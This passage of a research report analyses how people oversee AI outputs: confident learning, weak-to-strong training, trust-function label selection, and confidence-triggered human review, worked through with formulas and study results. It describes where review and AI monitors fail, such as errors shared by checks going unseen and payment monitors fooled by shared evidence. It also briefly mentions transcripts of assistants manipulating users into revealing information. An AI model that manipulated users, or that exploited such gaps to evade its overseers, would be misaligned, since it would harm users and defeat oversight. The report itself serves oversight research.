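| 20% | 80% | 32% | 50% | 6% |
| 40% | 60% | 48% | 50% | 31% |

When the model disagrees with a label, the label is more likely to be the wrong one only if the model is more accurate than the labels. In the last row, the two are equally accurate. An expert who checks the flagged labels finds that half are wrong, only slightly more than the 40% in a random selection. Nearly a third of the labels that the model accepts are also wrong. Results on hard tasks tend to resemble this row because both the supervisor and the model make more mistakes on them.

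An overseer can use the model's confidence to rank disagreements by how likely the label is to be wrong. If that confidence is calibrated, it can replace $a$ in the formula for each answer. With 20% of labels wrong, the label is wrong in 96% of disagreements at 99% confidence, but in only 27% at 60% confidence. If the model is overconfident and is right on only 60% of the hard questions to which it gives 99% confidence, the overseer will expect 96% of those flags to be correct when only 27% are.

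When the model and the supervisor make the same error, they agree, so the method doesn't flag it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong and the model is 90% accurate, so it makes 100 errors. If its errors are independent of the supervisor's, 20 of them fall on wrong labels, and the model flags the other 180 wrong labels along with 80 correct ones. If 60 of its errors fall on wrong labels instead, it flags 140 wrong labels and 40 correct ones. The share of flags that are correct rises from 69% to 78%, so the method looks better to the expert who checks them, but it misses 60 wrong labels instead of 20.

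(With more than two options, the model and the label can both be wrong in different ways, so some questions that both get wrong still raise a flag.)

### Confident learning

A model that has trained on a wrong label may simply have memorised it. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a way to find wrong labels in a dataset even when those labels are the only ones available for training. It has four steps:

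1. **Out-of-sample probabilities.** Split the dataset into four parts, train a model on three and have it predict the fourth. After four rounds, every example has a set of predicted probabilities from a model that never saw its label.
2. **Class thresholds.** For each class $j$, average the probability of $j$ over the $n_j$ examples that carry that label: $t_j = \frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{x\,\text{labelled}\,j}\hat p_j(x)$.
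3. **Count matrix.** Count an example with label $i$ as truly belonging to class $j$ if its probability for $j$ is at least $t_j$. If several classes pass, choose the most probable one. If none does, leave the example out.
4. **Flagged labels.** Flag every example whose counted class differs from its label.

In an example from the paper, the threshold is 0.6 for foxes and 0.8 for dogs. An image labeled "fox" with a dog probability of 0.85 counts as a dog, so the method flags it. If the probabilities were 0.7 for dog and 0.25 for fox, the image would pass neither threshold, so the method would not count it, even though "dog" is the model's best guess.

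The count matrix also gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong. The numbers here are made up:

| Given label | Counted as fox | Counted as dog | Not counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox (100 images) | 60 | 15 | 25 |
| Dog (200 images) | 8 | 152 | 40 |

The method flags 23 images directly. Scaling each row up to its full number of images gives 20 dogs among the images labeled "fox" and 10 foxes among those labeled "dog", so about 30 of the 300 labels are wrong. One variant of the method then removes the 20 images labeled "fox" with the lowest fox probability and the 10 images labeled "dog" with the lowest dog probability.

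The thresholds correct for some overconfidence. If the model gives inflated probabilities to every dog image, the dog threshold rises too. But each threshold is an average over a whole class, so it can't correct for a model that is overconfident only on the hard images in that class.

Northcutt and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after deliberately switching some of the labels. With 20% of labels wrong, the basic version found 86% to 88% of the errors, and 67% to 70% of its flags were correct. With 40% wrong, models trained after the flagged images were removed reached about 87% accuracy, compared with 57% to 61% for ordinary training. With 70% wrong, they reached only 32% to 42%.

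The results on natural errors are weaker. Of 500 randomly chosen flagged labels in ImageNet, a much larger image collection, 58% had a real problem, counting images that fit several labels and classes that overlap. On Amazon reviews, a simple text model confidently misread sarcasm, giving a higher rating to a one-star review that read "So this is what today's music has become?" *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found a mismatch on CIFAR-10 between the errors that confident learning flags and those that people recognise.

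The artificial errors were easier to find partly because they satisfied the method's main assumption, that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, a leopard image may be labelled "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but every leopard image has the same chance of being labelled "jaguar". Real labellers make more mistakes on blurred images than on clear ones, and the model probably does too.

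### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Instead of flagging labels for an expert, developers can let a strong model overrule some of them during training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a small-scale version of a future problem, in which people would have to supervise models more capable than themselves. A small model played the part of the human supervisor. Burns and colleagues trained it on correct labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their measure of success was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

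$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model with correct labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the strong model reaches 90% when trained on correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half of the gap.

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, even with ordinary training. Across 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, they recovered close to none of it when the supervisor was very small. When they learned to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, they usually recovered about 10%.

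Ordinary training rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's mistakes along with its correct labels. Burns and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, that rewards the student for standing by its own answers:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\bigl(f(x), f_w(x)\bigr) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\bigl(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\bigr)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer is "true", $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's, and CE is cross-entropy, a penalty for differing from a target. The value $\hat f_t(x)$ is 1 if the student's probability is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The formula is equivalent to training the student on a single target that mixes the two judgments:

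$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w(x)+\alpha\,\hat f_t(x)$$

For example, the supervisor may give a true statement a probability of 0.2 while the student gives it 0.9. Ordinary training pulls the student down towards 0.2. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the value Burns and colleagues used for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80, so the student keeps its answer. They raised $\alpha$ gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student learned what the task was from the labels before its own predictions affected the target. They also set $t$ so that exactly half of each batch of examples was above it, which works only because half of the statements in these tasks were true.

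With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the extra term raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. For smaller students, the term made results slightly worse. The disagreement formula would suggest this, since a student that is hardly better than its supervisor gains little by overruling it.

The term treats a student probability just above the threshold the same as one near 1, and pushes both upwards. A student trained this way may therefore give more correct answers while its confidence becomes less informative. Burns and colleagues measured accuracy but not calibration.

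They also tried keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels about which the supervisor was most confident. The supervisor's confidence was usually well calibrated, but this selection helped only when the labels were very poor, at around 60% accuracy, and stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% accurate.

### The same error rate with different wrong labels

Burns and colleagues found that which labels were wrong mattered more than how many were wrong. They started with correct labels and reversed enough of them to match a weak supervisor's error rate. In different versions, they reversed labels at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest questions, on the questions where the strong model was least sure, or on those it confidently got right. The student's results varied widely even though the error rate was the same each time.

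Random errors do little damage because they follow no pattern. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, about 80 of every 100 similar questions still have the right label, and the student learns from the majority. If the same number of errors all fall on the longest questions, the student can fit every label with one simple rule, reversing its answer on long questions. Students learned such patterns quickly.

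In a simpler experiment, Burns and colleagues took the internal features that a model computes for school science questions and gave a weak classifier only some of them. A strong classifier had all of them and was trained on the weak one's labels. It could therefore reproduce every one of the weak classifier's mistakes, and it did not do much better than its supervisor. When the researchers replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the strong classifier became far more accurate than its labels.

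In the most extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, which made it trivial to copy. Average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term.

This result is a reason for caution about human supervision. Burns and colleagues point out that the small models' mistakes may have been unusually hard to copy, since larger students agreed with them less often. A future model trained on vast amounts of human writing will probably be good at predicting what a person would say, including when the person is wrong. On hard questions, where many people make the same mistake, the model may then give the label it expects from a person instead of disagreeing with it.

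### When copying a mistake costs the student more than correcting it

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain these results in terms of what a student must give up to copy a mistake. They reject confident learning's assumption that labeling errors are random in this setting, because a weak model gives the same input the same wrong label every time.

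Their example is a crude rule for sorting reviews that labels any text containing "incredible" positive and any text containing "horrible" negative. The rule gets "an incredible waste of money" wrong. A student that only counts words can reproduce the rule perfectly by giving weight only to those two words, so it repeats every mistake. A student that represents the meaning of whole sentences places that review close to "a horrible waste of money", which the rule correctly labels negative, so it can't easily call one positive and the other negative.

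The theory makes this precise with a property called expansion. Two texts are neighbours if they are similar in a chosen sense, such as being paraphrases of each other. Let $U$ be any sufficiently large group of wrongly labelled examples and $N(U)$ all of their neighbours. Expansion holds with factor $c$ if

$$\Pr\bigl(N(U)\mid\text{correctly labelled}\bigr) > c\,\Pr\bigl(U\mid\text{wrongly labelled}\bigr)$$

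Suppose the rule labels 900 of 1,000 negative reviews correctly and 100 wrongly, and $c = 0.5$. If a student copies 40 of the wrong labels, or 40% of them, the neighbours of those 40 reviews include more than 20% of the correctly labelled reviews, or more than 180. If the student gives neighbours the same answer, it matches 40 wrong labels but misses more than 180 correct ones. Training to match all the labels, including the wrong ones, then favours a student that doesn't copy the mistakes. With $c = 0.05$, copying the 40 wrong labels could mean missing as few as 18 correct ones, in which case training would favour copying.

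Earlier theories assumed that a student gives the same answer to every neighbour of an example, which real models don't do. Lang and colleagues need this only for most neighbours of most examples, but they assume that fewer than half of the labels in each class are wrong. They also show that researchers can test for expansion on a finite sample of data, and report evidence that it holds in their own limited experiments.

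Correction could fail on hard questions. If the weak supervisor gets nearly every question on an advanced topic wrong, the questions most similar to each mislabelled one will mostly be mislabelled too, so the strong model can easily learn to repeat the mistakes. Correction should work best when the supervisor's errors are scattered and worst when it gets most of a subject wrong.

### Learning which of the weak supervisor's labels to trust

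*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026), a more recent paper, returns to selecting labels before training. Its trust function is a kind of probe, a small neural network that reads the weak model's activations at the last token of an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. The method doesn't use the strong model's confidence. The researchers fit the probe on questions with known answers, use it to score the weak model's labels on questions without known answers, and train the strong model only on the highest-scoring labels.

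For general knowledge, they fitted the function on MMLU's exam questions and applied it to five other multiple-choice sets. For mathematics, they fitted it on MATH, applied it to the harder problems of OMNI-MATH and tested the students on AIME, a school competition. For chess, all the puzzles came from the same source. The table shows the students' accuracy in percent after training on equal numbers of labels.

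| Task and models | No training | Random weak labels | Weak labels with highest confidence | Weak labels with highest trust | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, OLMo2 1B → 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B → 8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B → 13B | 0 | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
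| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 0 | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Selecting weak labels by trust score gave better results than selecting them by the weak model's own confidence in every row. In four of the five rows, the results were within a point of those from correct labels, or better. But selection contributed little to the large gains in the mathematics row, where randomly chosen weak labels recovered 84% of the improvement that correct labels gave and trust scores raised this to 91%.

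The scores were also less reliable on harder mathematics. Their AUROC was 0.92 on the new knowledge questions and 0.83 on OMNI-MATH, and the share of selected labels that were correct fell from 98% to 69%. The scores got worse again when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

The function also tends to select easy questions. The chess puzzles it selected had lower difficulty ratings than the full set. This difference didn't explain the largest students' better results, because randomly chosen labels with the same mix of difficulty gave the 14-billion-parameter student only 35.9%. But a developer who used the function to improve a model on hard problems would have few hard examples to train on. Burns and colleagues found that training on easy chess puzzles, even with correct answers, improved models' average results but not their results on the hardest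 puzzles.

An overseer may prefer to limit the share of wrong labels instead of fixing how many to keep. Uzunoğlu and colleagues do this by marking a small sample from the new questions. If $\hat r$ is the observed share of wrong labels among the $n$ sampled labels above a given trust score, then with probability $1-\delta$ the true share is at most

$$\hat r+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 600 such labels, 5% of them wrong and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 10%. In their test with a 10% limit, the rule kept 16% of the labels. The guarantee applies to one threshold chosen in advance, so trying many and keeping the best weakens it. It also requires someone who can mark the new questions correctly, and hard tasks lack such a person.

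In the chess experiments, about 5% of the moves that the trust function selected differed from the listed solution. Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, often rated the selected move higher. When the researchers replaced those moves with the listed solutions, students did slightly worse, and the largest student's accuracy fell from 44.1% to 43.6%. The differences are small, but they suggest that some of the weak model's apparent errors were errors in the listed solutions.

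### Finding mistakes in experts' answers

Capable models now find such mistakes in the work of specialists. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics from researchers who had worked out the answers. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. Several answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra differed from the experts' and at first counted as errors. Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts and found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. In each of these cases, the model's answer matched the corrected solution. Its final score was 49 out of 50, and no other model solved the remaining problem.

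This is the favourable end of the disagreement formula, where the model is more accurate than the labels. The answers were numbers that were hard to guess, so two wrong answers were unlikely to match by chance. The model and an expert could still have made the same mistake, particularly because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems. In that case, the model's answer would have been marked correct and the error would have gone unnoticed.

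In a larger audit, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on four sets of physics questions. Physics doctoral students then examined all 250 questions on which the grading system had rejected all of the model's attempts.

| Question set | Questions | Rejected | Faulty question or key | Grading mistake | Model mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
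| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |

The model was at fault in only 12 of the 250 cases. Many of the others were failures of automatic graders, which rejected correct formulas written in an unfamiliar form. In the 155 cases that remain without those failures, the question or the answer key was at fault in 143, or 92%. One reference formula always came out as zero. Another question asked for an electron's time of flight but gave neither a distance nor a speed. A question like that has no right answer, so finding a fault in the question doesn't prove that the model's answer was correct. Taken at face value, these scores would also make the model seem far more overconfident than it was, because correct answers look like confident errors when the key is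 wrong.

The reviewers' verdicts are also uncertain. Two people reviewed 196 of the questions and chose the same category for 71% of them, and a third review settled the rest. Reviewers also saw a preliminary assessment written by an AI system, which may have made them more likely to side with the model, as people often do when they expect it to be right.

Neither physics study used the model's confidence to choose which mismatches to check, because the experts could check them all. With thousands of mismatches, they would need a ranking, and nobody has yet shown how well confidence would rank mismatches on questions this hard.

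The audit of the four sets could not find faulty questions on which the model and the key agreed, because the reviewers looked only at rejected answers. A fifth set, CMT-Benchmark, gives an idea of how many such questions there may be. Ansari and colleagues had experts check all 50 of its questions on condensed matter theory, and the experts found 30 faulty. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed all four of its attempts on only 14 of the 50, so a check limited to those 14 would have missed at least 16 of the faulty questions. Some of the missed questions may have had a correct answer despite a missing assumption, but an auditor would have to check questions on which the model and the key agree to find out.

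## How many errors confidence-triggered review catches

Reviewers who read only low-confidence answers never see the errors in high-confidence ones. The number of errors left after review depends on how many were in low-confidence answers and how many of those the reviewers corrected.

### The errors left after review

Suppose a model gives $W$ wrong answers. Its confidence scores send $F$ of them to a reviewer, who fixes a share $g$ of those. The number of errors left is

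$$E = \underbrace{(W-F)}_{\text{confident errors never seen}} + \underbrace{(1-g)F}_{\text{flagged errors not fixed}} = W - gF$$

Take 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers with time to read 200. Calculating $F$ requires an assumption about the scores. Suppose the scores of right answers follow a bell curve and those of wrong answers follow another, equally wide but centred lower. AUROC then determines the distance between the two centres, in standard deviations:

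$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. At an AUROC of 0.80, $d$ is 1.19, and the 200 answers with the lowest scores include 57% of the wrong answers and 16% of the right ones. Reviewers therefore read about 57 errors and 143 right answers. The table is based on the assumption that they fix 60% of the errors they read.

| How answers reach reviewers | Errors flagged | Errors fixed | Flagged errors not fixed | Confident errors never seen | Errors left |
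|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect ranking | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| AUROC 0.80 | 57 | 34 | 23 | 43 | 66 |
| AUROC 0.60 | 30 | 18 | 12 | 70 | 82 |
| Random selection | 20 | 12 | 8 | 80 | 88 |

At an AUROC of 0.80, review leaves two-thirds of the errors uncorrected. At 0.60, it fixes six more errors than random selection would. Better reviewers can make up for some of this. Reviewers who fixed 90% of the errors they read would correct 51 errors at an AUROC of 0.80 but only 27 at 0.60.

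On harder tasks, all of these numbers can get worse at once. Suppose half of the 1,000 answers are wrong, AUROC is 0.60 and reviewers fix only 40% of the errors they read. They would read about 125 errors and fix 50. That is more than the 34 they fixed in the easier case, because most of the answers they read are now wrong. But it is only 10% of the 500 errors, so 450 remain.

### When review makes the answers better

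The formula doesn't count the right answers that reviewers sometimes replace with wrong ones. At an AUROC of 0.80, reviewers read 143 right answers and fix 34 wrong ones. If they replace 10% of those right answers with wrong ones, they introduce 14 new errors. If they replace more than 24%, they introduce more errors than they fix.

Let $q$ be the share of answers that reviewers read, $m$ the model's accuracy on those answers and $h$ the reviewers' accuracy on them. Accuracy on the released answers stays the same, so the overall gain from review is

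$$\text{gain} = q\,(h-m)$$

Review therefore helps only if the reviewers are more accurate than the model on the answers they receive. It doesn't matter who is more accurate overall. The same condition holds in terms of the share $g$ of errors that reviewers fix and the share $s$ of right answers that they spoil:

$$\frac{g}{s} > \frac{m}{1-m}$$

In the example, the model is right on 143 of the 200 reviewed answers, so $m/(1-m)$ is 2.5, and reviewers must be at least 2.5 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to wrong if review is not to lower accuracy. With random selection, the model is right on 180 of the 200, and the ratio must be at least 9. A poor confidence score wastes reviewers' time and gives them more right answers that they might change to wrong ones.

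The condition also determines where an overseer should set the confidence threshold for review. An answer should go to a reviewer if the reviewer is more likely than the model to get it right. If reviewers get about 70% of such answers right, the threshold should be near 70% for a calibrated model and higher for an overconfident one.

(An overseer who can withhold answers needs less from reviewers, because an expert may find a gap in a proof without being able to close it. If reviewers reject 60% of the flagged errors and 20% of the flagged right answers, the error rate among the answers that go out falls from 10% to 7%, at the cost of 29 right answers.)

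Two models with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *READY or Not*, which presents Scale AI's method for deciding whether an AI agent is fit for use, tested 16 agents on 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent had to determine from a patient's record whether kidney injury had occurred within 48 hours after a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of these cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To qualify for a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its audits, while Sonnet 5 needed review of only 29.6% because its stated confidence was a better guide to which answers were wrong.

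The study set its thresholds to reach 81% on the development cases, as a safety margin. By the formula above, clinicians would have had to review roughly 48% of the audits for either model if the audits were chosen at random, so GPT-5.4's confidence saved fairly little work. These figures also assume clinicians would get 90% of the reviewed cases right, which the study did not measure. Cases that are hard for a model may also be hard for clinicians.

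### Two experiments with real reviewers

Two experiments have measured how accurate people are on the answers that a model is unsure of. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI fact-checker that searches the web and judges whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini is accurate. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the level of agreement among the usable verdicts. People recruited online, who were not selected for fact-checking skill, judged the same 1,918 sentences. The researchers took the majority verdict of about five people per sentence and used it wherever the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. They used the AI's verdict everywhere else.

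*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the same idea on much more varied material. Its nine sources included Humanity's Last Exam, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, long stories and logic puzzles. For three of the sources, people read transcripts and decided whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The model was GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model from 2025, and the 420 human participants were again not specialists. The researchers left out one source on which the model was 98% accurate. They set the routing thresholds on 40% of the remaining questions and tested them on the other 952.

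| | Fact-checking experiment | Experiment with varied tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the test | 1,918 | 952 |
| Model alone | 87.7% | 68.9% |
| Human majority alone | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| Low-confidence answers sent to people | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| The same, when people also saw evidence | 91.3% | not tested |
| Low-confidence questions examined separately | 280 | 122 |
| Model's accuracy on those | 60.5% | 37.7% |
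| Human majority's accuracy on those | 71.3% | 35.2% |

The last two rows explain most of the difference. In the fact-checking experiment, people were 10.8 points more accurate than the model on the 280 sentences they took over, which made up 14.6% of the test. The gain formula gives 0.146 × 10.8 = 1.6 points, which matches the observed gain. In the other experiment, people were slightly less accurate than the model even where the model was least confident. Sending them all 122 of those questions would have lowered overall accuracy by about 0.3 points. The routing rules avoided this loss by sending people only a small share of the questions, and raised accuracy by 0.4 points.

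That gain amounts to four more right answers out of 952. Xu and colleagues estimate that their experiment had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect this small, so routing may not have helped at all. The gain also comes from the best of several routing rules. With a simple confidence threshold, it was 0.3 points.

The gain in the fact-checking experiment was statistically significant, but it may be somewhat overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose one of the best-performing thresholds using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. The review also took a lot of work, with roughly 1,500 individual judgments for 280 sentences, or about five per sentence.

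Even in this favourable case, most of the errors remained. The AI fact-checker made about 236 errors, and 111 of them were among the 280 low-confidence sentences, three times as many as in a random selection of the same size. The other 125 were confident errors that no reviewer saw. Reviewers left about 80 errors in the flagged set, or 43 when they had evidence to read. With evidence, confident errors made up about three-quarters of those remaining. Even flawless review of the flagged sentences would have raised accuracy only to 93.5%.

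### Why routing worked better for fact-checking

The model was more accurate than the people by 7 points in the fact-checking experiment and by 19 in the test with varied tasks. When the model is much more accurate, people can improve its answers on fewer questions. In the test with varied tasks, the model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions. A system that identified exactly those questions would have reached about 78% accuracy, so routing achieved about a twentieth of the possible gain.

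Shared errors reduced that possible gain. If people's errors had been independent of the model's, people would have correctly answered about half of the questions the model got wrong, or nearly 16% of the test instead of the actual 8.9%. Participants could consult AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, which may have made their mistakes more like the model's.

The model got 76 of the 122 low-confidence questions wrong. People answered 19 of those 76 correctly (25%), but gave wrong answers to 22 of the 46 questions that the model got right (48%). People who judged the low-confidence sentences in the fact-checking experiment did far better. Individually and without help, they were right on about 62% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, and wrong on about 29% of those it got right.

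Confidence was also less useful in the experiment with varied tasks, even though Xu and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.80 on 191 low-confidence questions. These questions came from eight sources of very different difficulty, and mixing easy and hard questions raises AUROC even if confidence is a poor guide to which answers are right among questions of equal difficulty. Among the low-confidence test questions, for example, the model got none of the 11 from Humanity's Last Exam right but 14 of the 17 about suspicious assistants.

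Even a high AUROC would not have been enough, because the reviewer also has to be right. The model's low confidence on the 11 exam questions was justified, but people also got all 11 wrong, so sending those questions to a reviewer gained nothing.

The opposite problem appeared in the transcripts of suspicious assistants. On one source, called Hidden Agenda, people were slightly more accurate than the model (83% against 82%), and the two made almost entirely different mistakes. People noticed when an assistant manipulated a user into revealing something, while the model noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. People could add the most on this kind of task, but the model's confidence was no help in deciding when to ask them. All 39 ways of calculating confidence that the researchers tried had an AUROC close to 0.50 on the three sources of transcripts.

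The two experiments had similar results on similar tasks. In the test with varied tasks, three of the four extra right answers came from FACTS Search, a set of factual questions whose answers people can look up. Routing raised accuracy on FACTS Search by about 1.6 points, the same as in the fact-checking experiment. The fourth extra right answer came from GPQA and is less reliable because the right option was always listed first. Three answers are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the type of task matters more than how the researchers ran the experiments.

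An overseer might therefore do better by also using the type of question to decide which answers to review. In FACTS Search, all 12 questions that people got right and the model got wrong needed only one simple lookup. The model did well on questions that required several facts in a row. Xu and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so a review rule based on it still needs to be tested on new questions.

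### What happens as models improve

A better model makes fewer errors, so its reviewers can more easily do more harm than good. Suppose the model in the earlier example improves until only 20 of its 1,000 answers are wrong, while AUROC stays at 0.80 and reviewers still read 200 answers. They now read about 12 wrong answers and 188 right ones. If they fix 60% of the wrong answers, they gain about 7 right answers, but they lose that gain if they make more than 4% of the right answers wrong. Before the model improved, that limit was 24%.

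The overseer can respond by sending reviewers fewer answers, only those on which they are still more accurate than the model. This requires confidence to stay informative among the few answers with the lowest scores. Once the confidence score can't pick out any group of answers on which reviewers are more accurate, replacing the model's answers with theirs only lowers accuracy.

People can still contribute without being better than the model if the overseer combines the two judgments instead of choosing one. In Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, 171 neuroscience experts and three Llama 2 models tried to tell real study summaries from versions with altered results. The researchers combined the judgments with the formula

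$$\Pr(\text{first version is real}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_H x_H+\beta_M x_M)}}$$

Here $x_H$ and $x_M$ are the confidence of the human expert and the model. Each is positive if that judge chose the first version and negative if it chose the second. The weights $\beta_H$ and $\beta_M$ come from past cases and reflect how reliable each judge has been. A confident expert can therefore outweigh a model with low confidence, and vice versa.

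Adding a human improved every combination of models, even though the models were slightly more accurate than the experts. Yáñez and colleagues attribute this to the fact that confidence rose with accuracy for both, and that different cases were difficult for people and for models. But they chose models and test cases to keep the gap in accuracy small, and they warn that people may have nothing to add to a vastly superior model. The method also saves no expert time, because it requires a human judgment on every case.

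Reviewers can improve too. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with the same pool of people, who had more practice by then, individual unassisted judgments were 82.7% accurate, up from 75.1%. Routing then reached 90.3%. Reviewers can practice like this when tasks are similar and someone can tell them how they did, but they have little chance to learn from their mistakes on research problems that nobody has solved.

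### Random audits of confident answers

A random audit of confident answers has to be large to show that errors are rare. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ independent answers is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean audit:

$$p_{\max} = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an audit of 300 released answers finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 100 errors in every 10,000 released answers. If the audit finds three errors, the rate could be as high as about 2.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 audited answers with no errors. These upper limits are all higher if the auditors miss some errors.

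Auditing a random sample of unreviewed answers is a good way to detect a serious problem. In the fact-checking experiment, 7.6% of the verdicts released without review were wrong, so a random sample of 300 would have contained about 23 errors. An audit is much less useful for removing errors, because it finds only those in the sample.

Audits also take time from the review of low-confidence answers. Suppose the reviewers in the first example (AUROC of 0.80, 100 errors) spend 40 of their 200 reviews on randomly chosen confident answers. They then read about 53 errors, 51 among the 160 answers with the lowest confidence and 2 in the audit, instead of the 57 they would have read without an audit. An audit of 40 answers is too small to be very informative, but eight batches of work would provide 320 audited answers.

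*READY or Not* adds two rules for such audits. The overseer must fix the threshold before looking at the audit results, and any later change to it requires a new sample. Cases from the same patient or customer don't count as independent, so 300 cases from 30 patients provide less evidence than 300 cases from 300 different patients.

### A second model's disagreement as a trigger

A second model can look at every answer, including the confident ones. An overseer can send an answer to a reviewer if either the first model's confidence is low or the second model disagrees. How much this helps depends on how often the second model misses the errors that the confidence score has already missed. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, write the chance that two checks both miss an error as

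$$\Pr(M_1 \text{ and } M_2) = \Pr(M_1)\,\Pr(M_2\mid M_1)$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the events that each check misses it. In the example with an AUROC of 0.80, the confidence score misses 43 of the 100 errors. Suppose the second model disagrees with 70% of the first model's errors overall. If the two checks were independent, it would catch 30 of the 43 and leave 13. But it may disagree with only 40% of the confident errors, because both models learned the same misconceptions. It then catches 17 and leaves 26.

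The second model will also disagree with some right answers. If it disagrees with 10% of the 757 right answers that scored high enough to skip review, reviewers have to read 76 right answers along with the 17 errors. About 18% of the extra answers they read would be wrong, which is less than the 28% among low-confidence answers but more than three times the 5% in a random audit. Reviewers with time left over would therefore find more errors by reading these disagreements than by reading random confident answers, though only a random audit gives an estimate of the error rate.

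The second model may help more if it reads different evidence. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several AI agents work together. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures are uncertain because an AI model did the annotation, but they suggest that a separate model could catch many errors by reading the evidence that the agents ignored. Wang and colleagues also describe a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which only evidence that the monitors shared reliably fooled them. Counting independent sources of evidence instead of the monitors' votes reduced the share of correct payments that were blocked from 7.4% to 0.9%, with no loss of safety.

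### Giving reviewers better tools

Reviewers may fix more errors if they get the right kind of help. Jain and colleagues showed different groups of people different parts of the AI fact-checker's work. On the low-confidence sentences, accuracy clearly improved only when people saw the search results with quotations that the AI had selected, without its reasoning or verdict. This raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. People became more accurate where the AI's verdict was right and did no worse where it was wrong.

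People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when the AI was right, at 84% to 86%. But they did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing people the AI's confidence did not prevent this.

The overall rise from 89.3% to 91.3% probably overstates the value of the evidence, because the people who saw it took part later than those who worked unassisted, and some had already practised in earlier rounds. By the final round, when everyone had more practice, the evidence no longer made a significant difference. In that round, showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

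Xu and colleagues tested two other kinds of help on their low-confidence questions. In one, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from questions the model had got right, where accuracy rose by 17 points. On the questions it had got wrong, which are the ones review is supposed to correct, accuracy rose by 5 points, and the rise was not statistically significant.

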